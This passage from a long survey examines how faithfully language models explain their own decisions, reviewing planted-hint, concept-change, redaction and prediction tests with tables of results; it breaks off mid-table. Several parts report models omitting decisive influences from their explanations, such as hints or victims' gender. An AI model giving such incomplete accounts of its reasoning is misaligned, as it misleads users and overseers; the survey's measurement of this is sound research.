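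Such a rate is therefore hard to interpret alone, and a difference between two studies can easily reflect the wording of their hints. Comparisons within one study are safer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) gave the same cues to reasoning models and to ordinary ones, and found that the reasoning models mentioned them significantly more often. The difference held for several types of cue and after a correction for false positives. The paper suggests that developers' use of fixed rules to reward reasoning models may encourage faithful reasoning, but that is a guess, because developers have not documented the training of all these models.

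Even at the higher figure for DeepSeek-R1, about a quarter of the influenced responses did not mention the hint. The test also detects only explanations that are incomplete because they omit a decisive cue. An explanation that mentions the cue can pass and still be wrong about everything else.

Researchers can also test a chain of thought by altering it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues changed steps such as "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6" and checked whether the final answer changed to match. If it doesn't, the model may not be using the written steps. But Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that the model could have treated the false step as a typo and ignored it.

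### Changing one concept

A planted hint is artificial, and a model's explanations might mention it but leave out the influence of an ordinary part of the input, such as an applicant's surname. Researchers can look for such influences with concept-change tests, in which they change one concept in the input, measure how much the answers change, and compare this with how often the explanations mention the concept. Matton and colleagues used this approach in 2025.

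The table shows what the bank might find, with invented figures.

| Concept changed | Decisions that change | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 30% | 85% |
| Late payments | 22% | 70% |
| Surname | 12% | 0% |
| Years at present address | 1% | 40% |

The explanations in this example omit the surname, which affects the decisions, and cite the number of years at an address, which barely affects them. A planted-cue test would not have detected either problem.

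*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this sort. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle would have led it to continue both times, so the victims' gender, which the explanation left out, seems to have decided the choice. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could account for a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

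Mayne and colleagues criticize tests that change one concept at a time for two reasons. First, like leave-one-out, these tests miss combinations. Suppose either high debt or a missed payment is enough for a refusal. If an applicant has both, changing the debt alone won't change the decision, so a correct explanation that mentions the debt would seem unfaithful. Second, the altered inputs may be impossible. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to records of breast-cancer patients, it produced medically inconsistent cases. Deletion tests have the same weakness, and their altered text reads less naturally.

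The tests also give conflicting results on whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. According to Mayne and colleagues, Matton and colleagues found that larger models did worse, Siegel and others found that they did better, and Parcalabescu and Frank got mixed results. These studies used different tests, so they may not be measuring the same property.

### Asking the model to remove what mattered

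Madsen and colleagues tested self-explanations using only prompts. They asked a model to classify a text and then, for example, to replace the most important words with "REDACTED", so that nobody could classify the text without them. In a new session, with no record of the earlier exchange, they asked the model to classify the redacted text and allowed it to answer "unknown". If it did, they counted the explanation as faithful. If it still gave the original answer, the redacted words had not been essential.

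They tested two other kinds of self-explanation in the same way. In one, the model listed the important words and a program redacted them. In the other, the model edited the text to reverse its answer. In their example, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, advised against hiring a biology graduate as a senior software engineer. When they asked for the smallest edit that would reverse this recommendation, it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. The edit passed the test because the model recommended the edited candidate in a new session.

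The experiment tested five open models from 2023 (two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon, and one of Mistral), with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks. No kind of explanation was reliable across all the models and tasks. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were the reversing edits for Llama 2, the word lists for Mistral and the redactions for the larger Falcon. The larger Llama 2's edits were consistently faithful only on film reviews, and its word lists only on two of the other tasks. Rewording the requests made little difference to its results, so its failures were not just due to the particular wording.

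Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not trust self-explanations in general. They also acknowledge some limits of the test. A model could pass by redacting the entire text, although none did. They discarded every case in which the model misclassified the original text, which is when a user most needs a faithful explanation. They could test only explanations that someone can turn into a change to the input, which excludes a free-form sentence such as "the tone is bitter throughout" because it doesn't specify what to remove.

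*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with three models of two to eight billion parameters. The words the models extracted agreed well with human judgement but did not always describe the decision fully. Edits meant to reverse the decision could be very faithful, but each needed checking, which takes only one more run of the model.

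### Words and highlights from the same model

The fairest way to compare the two forms is to get both from one model and give them the same test. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) did this with ChatGPT in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, using 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT classified each sentence, stated its confidence and gave every word an importance score between −1 and 1. Huang and colleagues also calculated LIME and leave-one-out scores for the same sentences. In one version of the experiment ChatGPT gave the word scores before its answer, and in the other it gave them afterwards. The two orders need different prompts, which can change the answers, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

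| Method | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Sufficiency, scores first | Comprehensiveness, answer first | Sufficiency, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The methods performed about equally well, but they often differed on which words mattered. ChatGPT's own scores were about as good as LIME's and far quicker to produce, because LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes for each explanation.

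Huang and colleagues suspect that the test was not sensitive enough to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. ChatGPT rated "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" as positive with a score of 0.90. After they deleted "ever", "greatest", "family-oriented" and "fantasy-adventure", it still gave the remaining text, "One of the, movies", a score of 0.80. When ChatGPT scored the words first, deleting a single word left its stated confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words. Huang and colleagues also had no access to ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they relied on the confidence it wrote, which was usually a round number.

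Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, avoided that last problem by using open models, whose probabilities they could read. They asked four models, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families, to pick out the words that supported their answers. They masked those words and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. For comparison, they also masked the words that scored highest on two gradient-based attribution methods. Some of the texts were short sentences from film reviews. The others were news articles that might contain signs of forced labour, and these averaged 945 tokens (words or word fragments).

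Masking the words that the models had picked generally lowered the probability faster than masking those ranked highest by the attribution methods, especially over the first 5% to 10% of the text. However, the comparison favored the models' words. The models supplied only an unordered set, so Brandl and Eberle tested the words and masked the most damaging ones first, whereas they kept the attribution methods' own order. When they masked the models' words in random order, the effect was much weaker. The models could therefore name a set that included influential words, but the experiment doesn't show that they could tell which of those words mattered most.

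The attribution methods often gave their highest scores to formatting, such as the marker that opens every text, or to publishers' names and dates. These scores may accurately reflect the model's low-level processing, which relies on such markers, but they don't show a reader what in the article suggested forced labour.

Brandl and Eberle also masked the words that human annotators had marked. This too had a strong effect, though usually a smaller one than masking the models' own choices. The annotators knew nothing about how these models worked, but they marked words that bear on the question, and a competent model will usually depend on such words. A self-explanation can pass a deletion test for the same reason, even if the model has no special knowledge of its own processing. Madsen and colleagues make the related point that a model that imitates people well enough, both in answering and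 in explaining, will produce explanations that match its behaviour.

Other evidence favours computed scores. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studies a task in which a model decides whether two database records describe the same thing. Self-explanations were fluent and took little computation but were relatively unfaithful, while attribution methods were substantially more reliable but took much more computation. The words a model listed as important often did not match the edits it proposed for reversing its answer. Ellmer, a compromise proposed in the paper, uses the self-explanation as a first guess about which parts of the records matter, then tests that guess by changing the records. This reduced running time while preserving the quality of the explanations.

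Neither form is consistently more faithful. The two tied in one study, the model's own words did better in another, and the computed scores did better in a third. Each study used different models, tasks and attribution methods. The comparisons cover only a narrow kind of verbal explanation, in which the model lists words, scores them or edits the input. They don't show whether a paragraph of reasons is more or less faithful than a highlight, because researchers have no agreed way to delete a paragraph's claims from an input.

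### Do these tests suit language models?

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, for three main reasons.

A language model's answers and explanations vary between runs, so a single changed answer after deleting the words named in an explanation may be due to chance. If repeating the same prompt changes 8% of the answers and deleting the named words changes 30%, the deletion accounts for only about 22 percentage points. A study that runs each prompt once can't separate the effect of the deletion from the variation between runs.

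Language models can also react to tiny differences in a prompt, such as a missing comma. If the answer changes when a test removes words from the input, the altered punctuation may be responsible rather than the loss of those words. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it only had to answer, but 85% or 88% when it also had to score the words.

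The third complaint is that a language model may not need the deleted words, because it can fill the gap from what it learned in training or by guessing. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can count against an explanation, since a model that gives the same answer without the supposedly decisive words probably didn't depend on them. But the model might have relied on the words when they were present and filled the gap only after they were removed, and a deletion test can't distinguish the two cases.

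The first two problems have practical remedies. Huang and colleagues turned off the randomness in ChatGPT's replies, and Brandl and Eberle measured probabilities instead of relying on one sampled answer. A researcher can also make harmless edits of the same size and subtract their effect. The third problem is harder, but it isn't a reason to prefer highlights to self-explanations, because highlights computed for the same language model are checked with the same deletion test.

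Madsen and colleagues cite another objection, Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such tests measure only whether an explanation is consistent with the model's outputs. Two models could give the same answers to every altered input but calculate them differently, and the same explanation would pass for both. This hardly matters to the loan applicant, who wants to know what the bank would decide if she paid off her debts, but it matters more to an engineer who needs to know how the model will behave on untested inputs.

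### When models stop falling for the cue

Planted-cue tests also become less informative as models improve, a problem Mayne and colleagues call a "vanishing signal". These tests can assess an explanation only if the cue changed the answer, and better models are harder to mislead. Suppose a hint changes 400 of an older model's 1,000 answers, and the explanations mention it in half of those cases. The true rate of acknowledgement is then probably between 45% and 55%. If the hint changes only 10 of a newer model's answers and the explanations mention it in 5, the true rate could plausibly be from about 24% to 76%. Tests that look for mistakes in a model's written reasoning have the same problem, because stronger models make fewer mistakes.

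The 2026 test still found the signal in DeepSeek-R1, but that model dates from January 2025. A model that ignores planted hints may still leave other influences out of its explanations, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with the victims' gender. Fewer failures on this test therefore don't mean that a model's explanations have become more faithful.

Developers have had the same problem. In the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues quote this as evidence that viable tests are lacking, and propose using a version of simulatability gain instead, which works even if nothing misleads the model. By that measure, recent models' explanations and chains of thought were informative, though far from complete.

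## Prediction tests with a language model as the reader

A language model can take the observer's place in a simulatability test. This is fast and cheap enough for very large experiments. One of the models that Mayne and colleagues used as an observer made more than 120,000 pairs of predictions. But a model's accuracy depends on its existing knowledge and the other text it has to read, as well as on the explanation, so the test can make an explanation look more or less useful than it is.

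### How the test works

The bank could run a counterfactual simulation test with a second language model, the reader, in place of a person. The reader receives an application, the model's decision and an altered application, for example one without the late payments, and predicts the model's decision on the altered one. It then predicts again after also receiving the model's explanation of the first decision. The simulatability gain is the reader's accuracy with the explanations minus its accuracy without them, measured over many applications.

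A reader that is right 95% of the time without explanations can gain at most 5 percentage points, however good they are. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise the reader's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the normalised gain is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, which means the reader makes a third fewer errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 is smaller in percentage points, but its normalised gain is 0.50. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the predictions worse. The measure is unstable when the reader makes few errors without explanations, because a few lucky guesses can then change it a lot.

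### Leaked answers and missing baselines

An explanation can raise the reader's accuracy without revealing anything about how the model decides. If the reader has to predict the decision on the same application that the explanation describes, "we refused you because your debts are high" states the answer. In 2020, Peter Hase and others proposed a correction for this, called leakage-adjusted simulatability. They also subtracted the reader's accuracy without explanations from its accuracy with them, and later studies have done the same. A counterfactual test avoids the most obvious leak because the reader predicts the decision on a different input from the one explained.

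In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) also kept the explanation separate from the case to be predicted. They wrote yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions, by filling five blanks in a template with different phrases. The reader, GPT-4, received ten similar questions with the tested model's answers and explanations. It then estimated how likely the tested model was to answer yes to a new question, which could contain phrases not in the examples.

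Mills and colleagues chose questions with no objectively correct answer. If they had asked about calculus, a textbook passage would have helped the reader find the right answers, and so predict the answers of any model that was good at calculus.

Mills and colleagues measured the reader's error with KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate of 60% when the true probability is 80% gives about 0.09. Without explanations, the average error was 0.10 for one of the two models tested and 0.08 for the other. Both were small open models from 2023. The researchers tried four kinds of explanation: self-explanations, similar questions that had received a different answer, and lists of the 25 highest-scoring words according to either attention weights or Integrated Gradients. The average error stayed between 0.08 and 0.10 with all of them, so none reliably helped.

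Mills and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all by testing it on an artificial model with a known formula. A rough description of which phrases pushed towards yes or no reduced the error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could use an explanation that was explicit enough. Ten people who made predictions for a sample of the original questions also did no better overall with explanations, although some explanations helped them with the hiring questions.

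Yanda Chen and others applied the counterfactual test to language models' self-explanations in 2024. According to Mayne and colleagues, Chen's team measured the reader's accuracy only with explanations, which leaves out how much the reader could have guessed without them. Chen's team also let a language model write the counterfactual inputs freely, and some of these tested something the explanation didn't cover. In one example, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The reader must then predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer doesn't show what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

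### Highlights and written reasons in the same test

Hong and Roth, whose earlier 2026 paper also tested people, used this method to compare highlights directly with self-explanations. They made 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage, and some questions looked reasonable but had no answer in the passage. Three small open models answered both questions in each pair and explained the first answer, and GPT-5 mini, the reader, had to predict the second answer. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly, apart from small formatting differences.

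The highlights came from MExGen, and a template turned them into sentences. One question asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, and the model answered "Arthur Woolf". The sentence highlight was the full text of the highest-scoring sentence, including Woolf's 1804 invention of a method to reduce heating and cooling. The word highlight was only "Arthur". A third version combined the two, and for a fourth, GPT-4o mini rewrote the highlights as one fluent sentence.

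The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the reader's accuracy.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence highlight | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Word highlight | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Sentence and word highlight | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

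Unsurprisingly, "Arthur" didn't help predict the answer to a different question. The rewrites were more fluent than the templates but much less useful, perhaps because they left out details. For example, the Woolf rewrite kept the patent but dropped the 1804 invention. Length doesn't explain the ranking, since Llama's chains of thought averaged 31 words, about the same as the rewrites and slightly fewer than the sentence highlights.

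The combined version was only about half as useful to Llama as the sentence highlight alone, even though it contains the whole highlight plus about nine extra words. Llama must have used the same information less well. A gain in this test therefore partly measures how a particular reader responds to particular wording.

Hong and Roth repeated the Llama part of the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader. Chains of thought still produced the largest gain, 17.9 points, but the gain from sentence highlights dropped from 16.9 to 3.9. After-the-fact explanations produced a gain of 1.6 points. Sentence highlights led after-the-fact explanations by nearly 14 points with the first reader but by about 2 with DeepSeek-R1, so only chains of thought had a large lead with both readers.

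### What the reader learned from a chain of thought

The reader in this experiment received both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage. Any explanation that quoted or summarised the passage therefore gave the reader new facts, which probably explains much of the ranking.

One of Hong and Roth's examples shows how this could work. The second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the reader predicted that the model would answer "1890". The model's chain of thought for the first question mentioned that the passage discussed only an Office of Western Medicine. After seeing it, the reader correctly predicted that the model would call the second question unanswerable. But the reader had learned a fact about the passage that it could have used to predict any competent model's answer.

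In another example, the model was asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür. According to the chain of thought, a man called El Temür had supposedly poisoned someone else, Kusala. The reader concluded that the model would find the question unanswerable, but the model answered "El Temür", apparently confusing the two victims. The reader had predicted this answer correctly before it saw the chain of thought, so learning more about the passage made it worse at predicting the mistake.

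To measure how much of the benefit was specific to the model, Hong and Roth gave the reader one model's chain of thought and asked it to predict another model's answers. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

| Chain of thought written by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

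A model's own chain of thought was always the most useful for predicting its decisions, with an average gain of 21.5 points. But another model's chain of thought gave an average gain of 19.6 points, about nine-tenths as much, even though that model had played no part in the decision.

Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model. The three models may also have similar habits, and some of the shared benefit would then be knowledge of how such models answer. Either way, the 24-point gain doesn't measure how much the chain of thought revealed about Llama's own reasoning.

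The same doubt applies to sentence highlights, although the transfer test didn't include them. Hong and Roth compared highlighted sentences with sentences picked at random from the passage. For Llama, the highlighted sentences gained 16.9 points and the random ones 4.5, so the attribution scores helped to choose useful sentences. But a sentence could be useful because it contained facts relevant to both questions, even if it showed little about how the model used them.

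A further experiment gave the predictor the passage. Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, either on their answers alone or on their answers and explanations. They then tested it on new questions with the passage but no explanation. Adding sentence highlights to the training changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and 0.2 points. Adding chains of thought raised it by 15.3 points for Llama but only 3.3 for Mistral. The small effect of highlights is consistent with their having helped the reader mainly by supplying text. However, learning from explanations in training differs from reading one before predicting, so the two experiments may not measure the same benefit.

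### When the reader has the whole input

Mayne and colleagues gave their readers the complete input in both conditions, so an explanation could not help by supplying missing facts. The inputs were short descriptions of people from public datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For most tasks, each counterfactual input was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. This avoids describing patients who could not exist and tests combinations of changes. They used 1,000 pairs for each of seven datasets.

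The experiment covered 18 models, the newest from late 2025, and averaged the predictions of five readers. Explanations improved the readers' accuracy in predicting every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", in which all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation.

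| Model explained | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalised gain | All five readers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

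Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but there was no clear trend with size among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The type of decision mattered more than size, with an average normalised gain of 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30%, meaning its explanations made readers' predictions less accurate.

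Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that answers partly at random can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated this effect by asking two models the same questions many times. A reader that always predicted Qwen 3 32B's most common answer would have had a normalised gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

The last column's label, "highly misleading", is slightly unfair because the count includes every case in which all five readers were wrong with the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it. The column is better read as the rate at which an explanation failed to prevent a shared error. In the income task, these failures were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. For this task at least, that is some evidence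 against the idea that models mainly hide their use of sensitive characteristics.

Mayne and colleagues also checked whether an explanation from any capable model would have worked just as well. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain dropped from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. The drops for the other three families were between these two in size, and all five drops were statistically significant.

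In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of factors, including her low salary and junior position. In the counterfactual record, she had more education and had been with the company longer. All five readers predicted GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

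Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Part of the difference could come from reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which an outside model can't read. But the Gemma 3 models still had a small advantage without writing such reasoning. The effect is real but modest. On average, outside explanations provided about 92% of the normalised gain from self-explanations, and self-explanations led to roughly one more correct prediction per hundred. That 92% is close to the share of the chain-of-thought gain that carried over between models in Hong and Roth's experiment, though the two studies used different tasks, models and readers.

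Another model could write the explanations equally well, perhaps because they helped by correcting the readers' tendency to expect too many decisions to change. When the model being explained had given the same answer to both records, readers without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the reader. With explanations, the range was 12% to 20%. An explanation that names two or three important features makes it easier to see that a change to some other feature probably doesn't matter, and an outside model can often guess those features.

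Better readers also gained less. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, eliminating 23% of its errors, while Qwen 3 32B improved from 65.0% to 76.9%, eliminating 34%. The reported gains depend on the readers as well as the explanations, and would probably be smaller with the strongest current models.

For the Qwen 3 models in this study, the explanations written for the user had a higher normalised gain than the full chains of thought, which averaged 722 words and were more than five times as long. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is because the useful parts were harder to find in the longer text and because the models had been told to name the important features only in the explanation. The contrast with Hong and Roth's result also makes sense if their short chains of thought helped mainly by describing a passage that the reader didn't have.

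### Readers that solve the task themselves

A reader can also predict a model's output well by doing the same task. If a film review is plainly hostile, the reader can guess that a classifier will call it negative without knowing anything about the classifier. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that this shortcut accounts for most of the readers' success in their experiments.

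The tests used classifiers that sort biographies by occupation, film reviews by verdict, news by topic and short texts by emotion. The reader, a language model, first studied 20 examples with the classifier's decisions and, in some conditions, explanations. It then predicted the decisions on 20 new texts. There were three kinds of explanation: LIME scores for words, short written reasons, and "concepts", which are groups of related words that summarise patterns inside the classifier. A second language model wrote the reasons because the classifiers couldn't write.

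The classifier had mislabeled half of the texts in the experiment, so a reader that always gave the correct label would match it only 50% of the time. But on several datasets, readers given only the category names, with no examples or explanations, matched it more than 70% of the time. This required matching at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, probably because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

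Adding explanations changed the predictions very little, with small gains for three of the four readers and a different pattern for the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. In a test on dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method summarised the main concept for dentists as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" and marked it as counting against the label. The readers' average score was 0.712 with both. Telling readers to imitate the classifier even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

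An earlier version of this test tried to stop the reader from solving the task itself by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations that leak the names. Their dummy explanation, which revealed only that Class_0 meant "surgeon", beat every genuine concept method. It contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it let the reader solve the task itself again.

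Poché and colleagues do not claim that the readers ignored the explanations, which may have contained little useful information. Gains were clearer on the emotion task, where categories such as anger and annoyance are hard to tell apart. The readers were also fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason step by step. A stronger reader might make better use of the same explanations.

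These findings cast the most doubt on studies that report only accuracy with explanations, as Yanda Chen and others did in 2024. Hong and Roth, Mayne and colleagues, and Mills and colleagues all included a comparison condition without explanations. The reader can solve the task in both conditions, so that ability alone can't produce a gain when explanations are added.

However, a reader that relies on its own judgement may overlook a good explanation, so the absence of a gain in *ALMANACS* doesn't prove that the four kinds of explanation were uninformative. Such an oversight is less likely in that study because its questions had no correct answers for the reader to work out, and because GPT-4 did improve when it received an explicit description of the artificial model. But that description was much clearer than anything the real methods produced.

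Subtracting a baseline also doesn't help if the explanation makes the task itself easier to solve. This is the main weakness of Hong and Roth's comparison, where a chain of thought or a quoted sentence could reveal what was in the passage. Mayne and colleagues' results are less affected by this problem, because their readers had the full record. Where the true outcome was known, the models they tested were right less than 60% of the time, so a reader that worked out the correct answers would have predicted the models poorly. But they didn't test highlights, so Hong and Roth's finding that sentence highlights are more useful than after-the-fact explanations still depends on readers that had never seen the passage.

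## Prediction tests with people

An explanation that helps a language model do well on a prediction test may not help a loan officer. The model's prompt can contain every example and explanation it needs, but the loan officer has to remember what she read last week. She also has her own opinions about who repays loans, gets tired, and may skip the explanation altogether.

### What a sound test needs

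The bank has to compare the officer's accuracy with and without explanations, as it would with a language-model reader. She can learn a lot from the past decisions themselves, so she should study the same ones both times, first without shading and then with it.

Participants should predict the model's decisions on cases shown without explanations, because an explanation could give away the answer. For instance, LIME's output includes an estimate of the model's predicted probability. According to Hase and Bansal, three earlier studies showed participants explanations of the same cases they were predicting.

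The bank can choose test cases so that the model is wrong in half of them, which stops the officer from predicting the model well just by judging the applicants herself. It should also require a prediction for every case, because if she could skip the hard ones, an explanation that covered only a few easy cases would appear to work very well.

Hase and Bansal combined these precautions in an experiment with 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, a student studied 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions for the new inputs. In the counterfactual test, the student predicted the output for each altered input twice, first without an explanation of the original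 output and then with one.

The design doesn't control for practice, which could account for part of any improvement. Every student made the second set of predictions after a second look at the same material, and no group repeated the exercise without explanations. Most of the improvements were so small, though, that practice can't have added much.

### Two gains among five methods

The students predicted the outputs of two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for census records.

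Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four alternatives. Anchor gives an if-then rule that usually holds for similar inputs. The decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes. The prototype method uses a separate network that classifies an input by its most similar stored example, and shows that example. The composite method combines LIME with these three. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the students' accuracy. The last two columns regroup the same answers by type of test.

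| Method | Film reviews | Census records | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The margins of error ranged from about 8 to 13 points. Only LIME on census records and the prototype method on counterfactual tests produced gains larger than their margins. With twenty comparisons, about one would exceed its margin by chance, and neither of these gains would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Both results are promising but need to be repeated.

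A plausible reason LIME works better on records than on reviews is that every census record has the same few entries. A student who learns that education counts heavily can use this for the next person, but one who learns that "funny" counted in favour of one film may not see the word again. A loan form is more like a census record than a review, so the bank's shaded forms may work well too.

One test item shows how an explanation can help. The model had classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept the funny moment. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks", which suggested the output would stay the same. Five of six students who had LIME or the prototype explanation predicted this correctly, compared with three of six beforehand.

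On another item, none of the methods helped. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" replaced "bittersweet", "rich" and "human". Anchor's rule depended on the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME had given the replaced words tiny weights, which wrongly suggested that replacing them would make no difference. With explanations, people got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

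The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had produced its output. On census records, the composite received 5.1, the second-highest rating, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal compared the ratings with individual predictions in the counterfactual test. For reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 changed the chance of a correct prediction by between −2.9 and 5.2 points, and the range for census records was almost the same. The ratings might have been weakly related to accuracy, but the bank could not use them to pick the explanation that helps its officers most.

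### Highlights on photographs and reviews

Some of the students said it was hard to remember what they had learned from the explanations. Other experiments gave people more practice or kept the highlight on the screen while they made their predictions.

In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues recruited 280 online workers to predict the behaviour of a model that answered questions about photographs. Each worker had one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The model's answers followed patterns that a person could learn. For example, when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the most common colour in the whole photograph.

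Workers became much better at predicting the model when they were told after each practice prediction what it had actually done. They predicted its exact answer 51% of the time, compared with 21% for workers without this feedback, and their predictions of its failures were 13 percentage points more accurate. Explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback, whether they were Grad-CAM maps, maps of the model's attention, or a chart of its confidence in its top five answers.

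The Grad-CAM maps did contain some useful information. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small network to predict the model's failures from the question and the map, and it was right 73% of the time, compared with 65% for a similar network that used ordinary image features instead of the map. But these networks learned from far more than 50 examples. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

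Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, let people experiment on classifiers that sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with 88% to 90% accuracy. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had few reliable opinions of their own to confuse with the model's behaviour. For each review, participants guessed the model's output, then had up to three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident, without changing the experience the review described. Most groups saw highlights that updated as they typed during the 20 practice reviews, but no group saw highlights during the 10 test reviews.

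The table gives the results for a BERT-based classifier. The prediction column covers both phases because participants always guessed before seeing any highlights.

| Help during practice | Correct predictions | Drop in confidence, practice (points) | Drop in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients highlights | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
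| Highlights from a linear copy | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| Linear-copy highlights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

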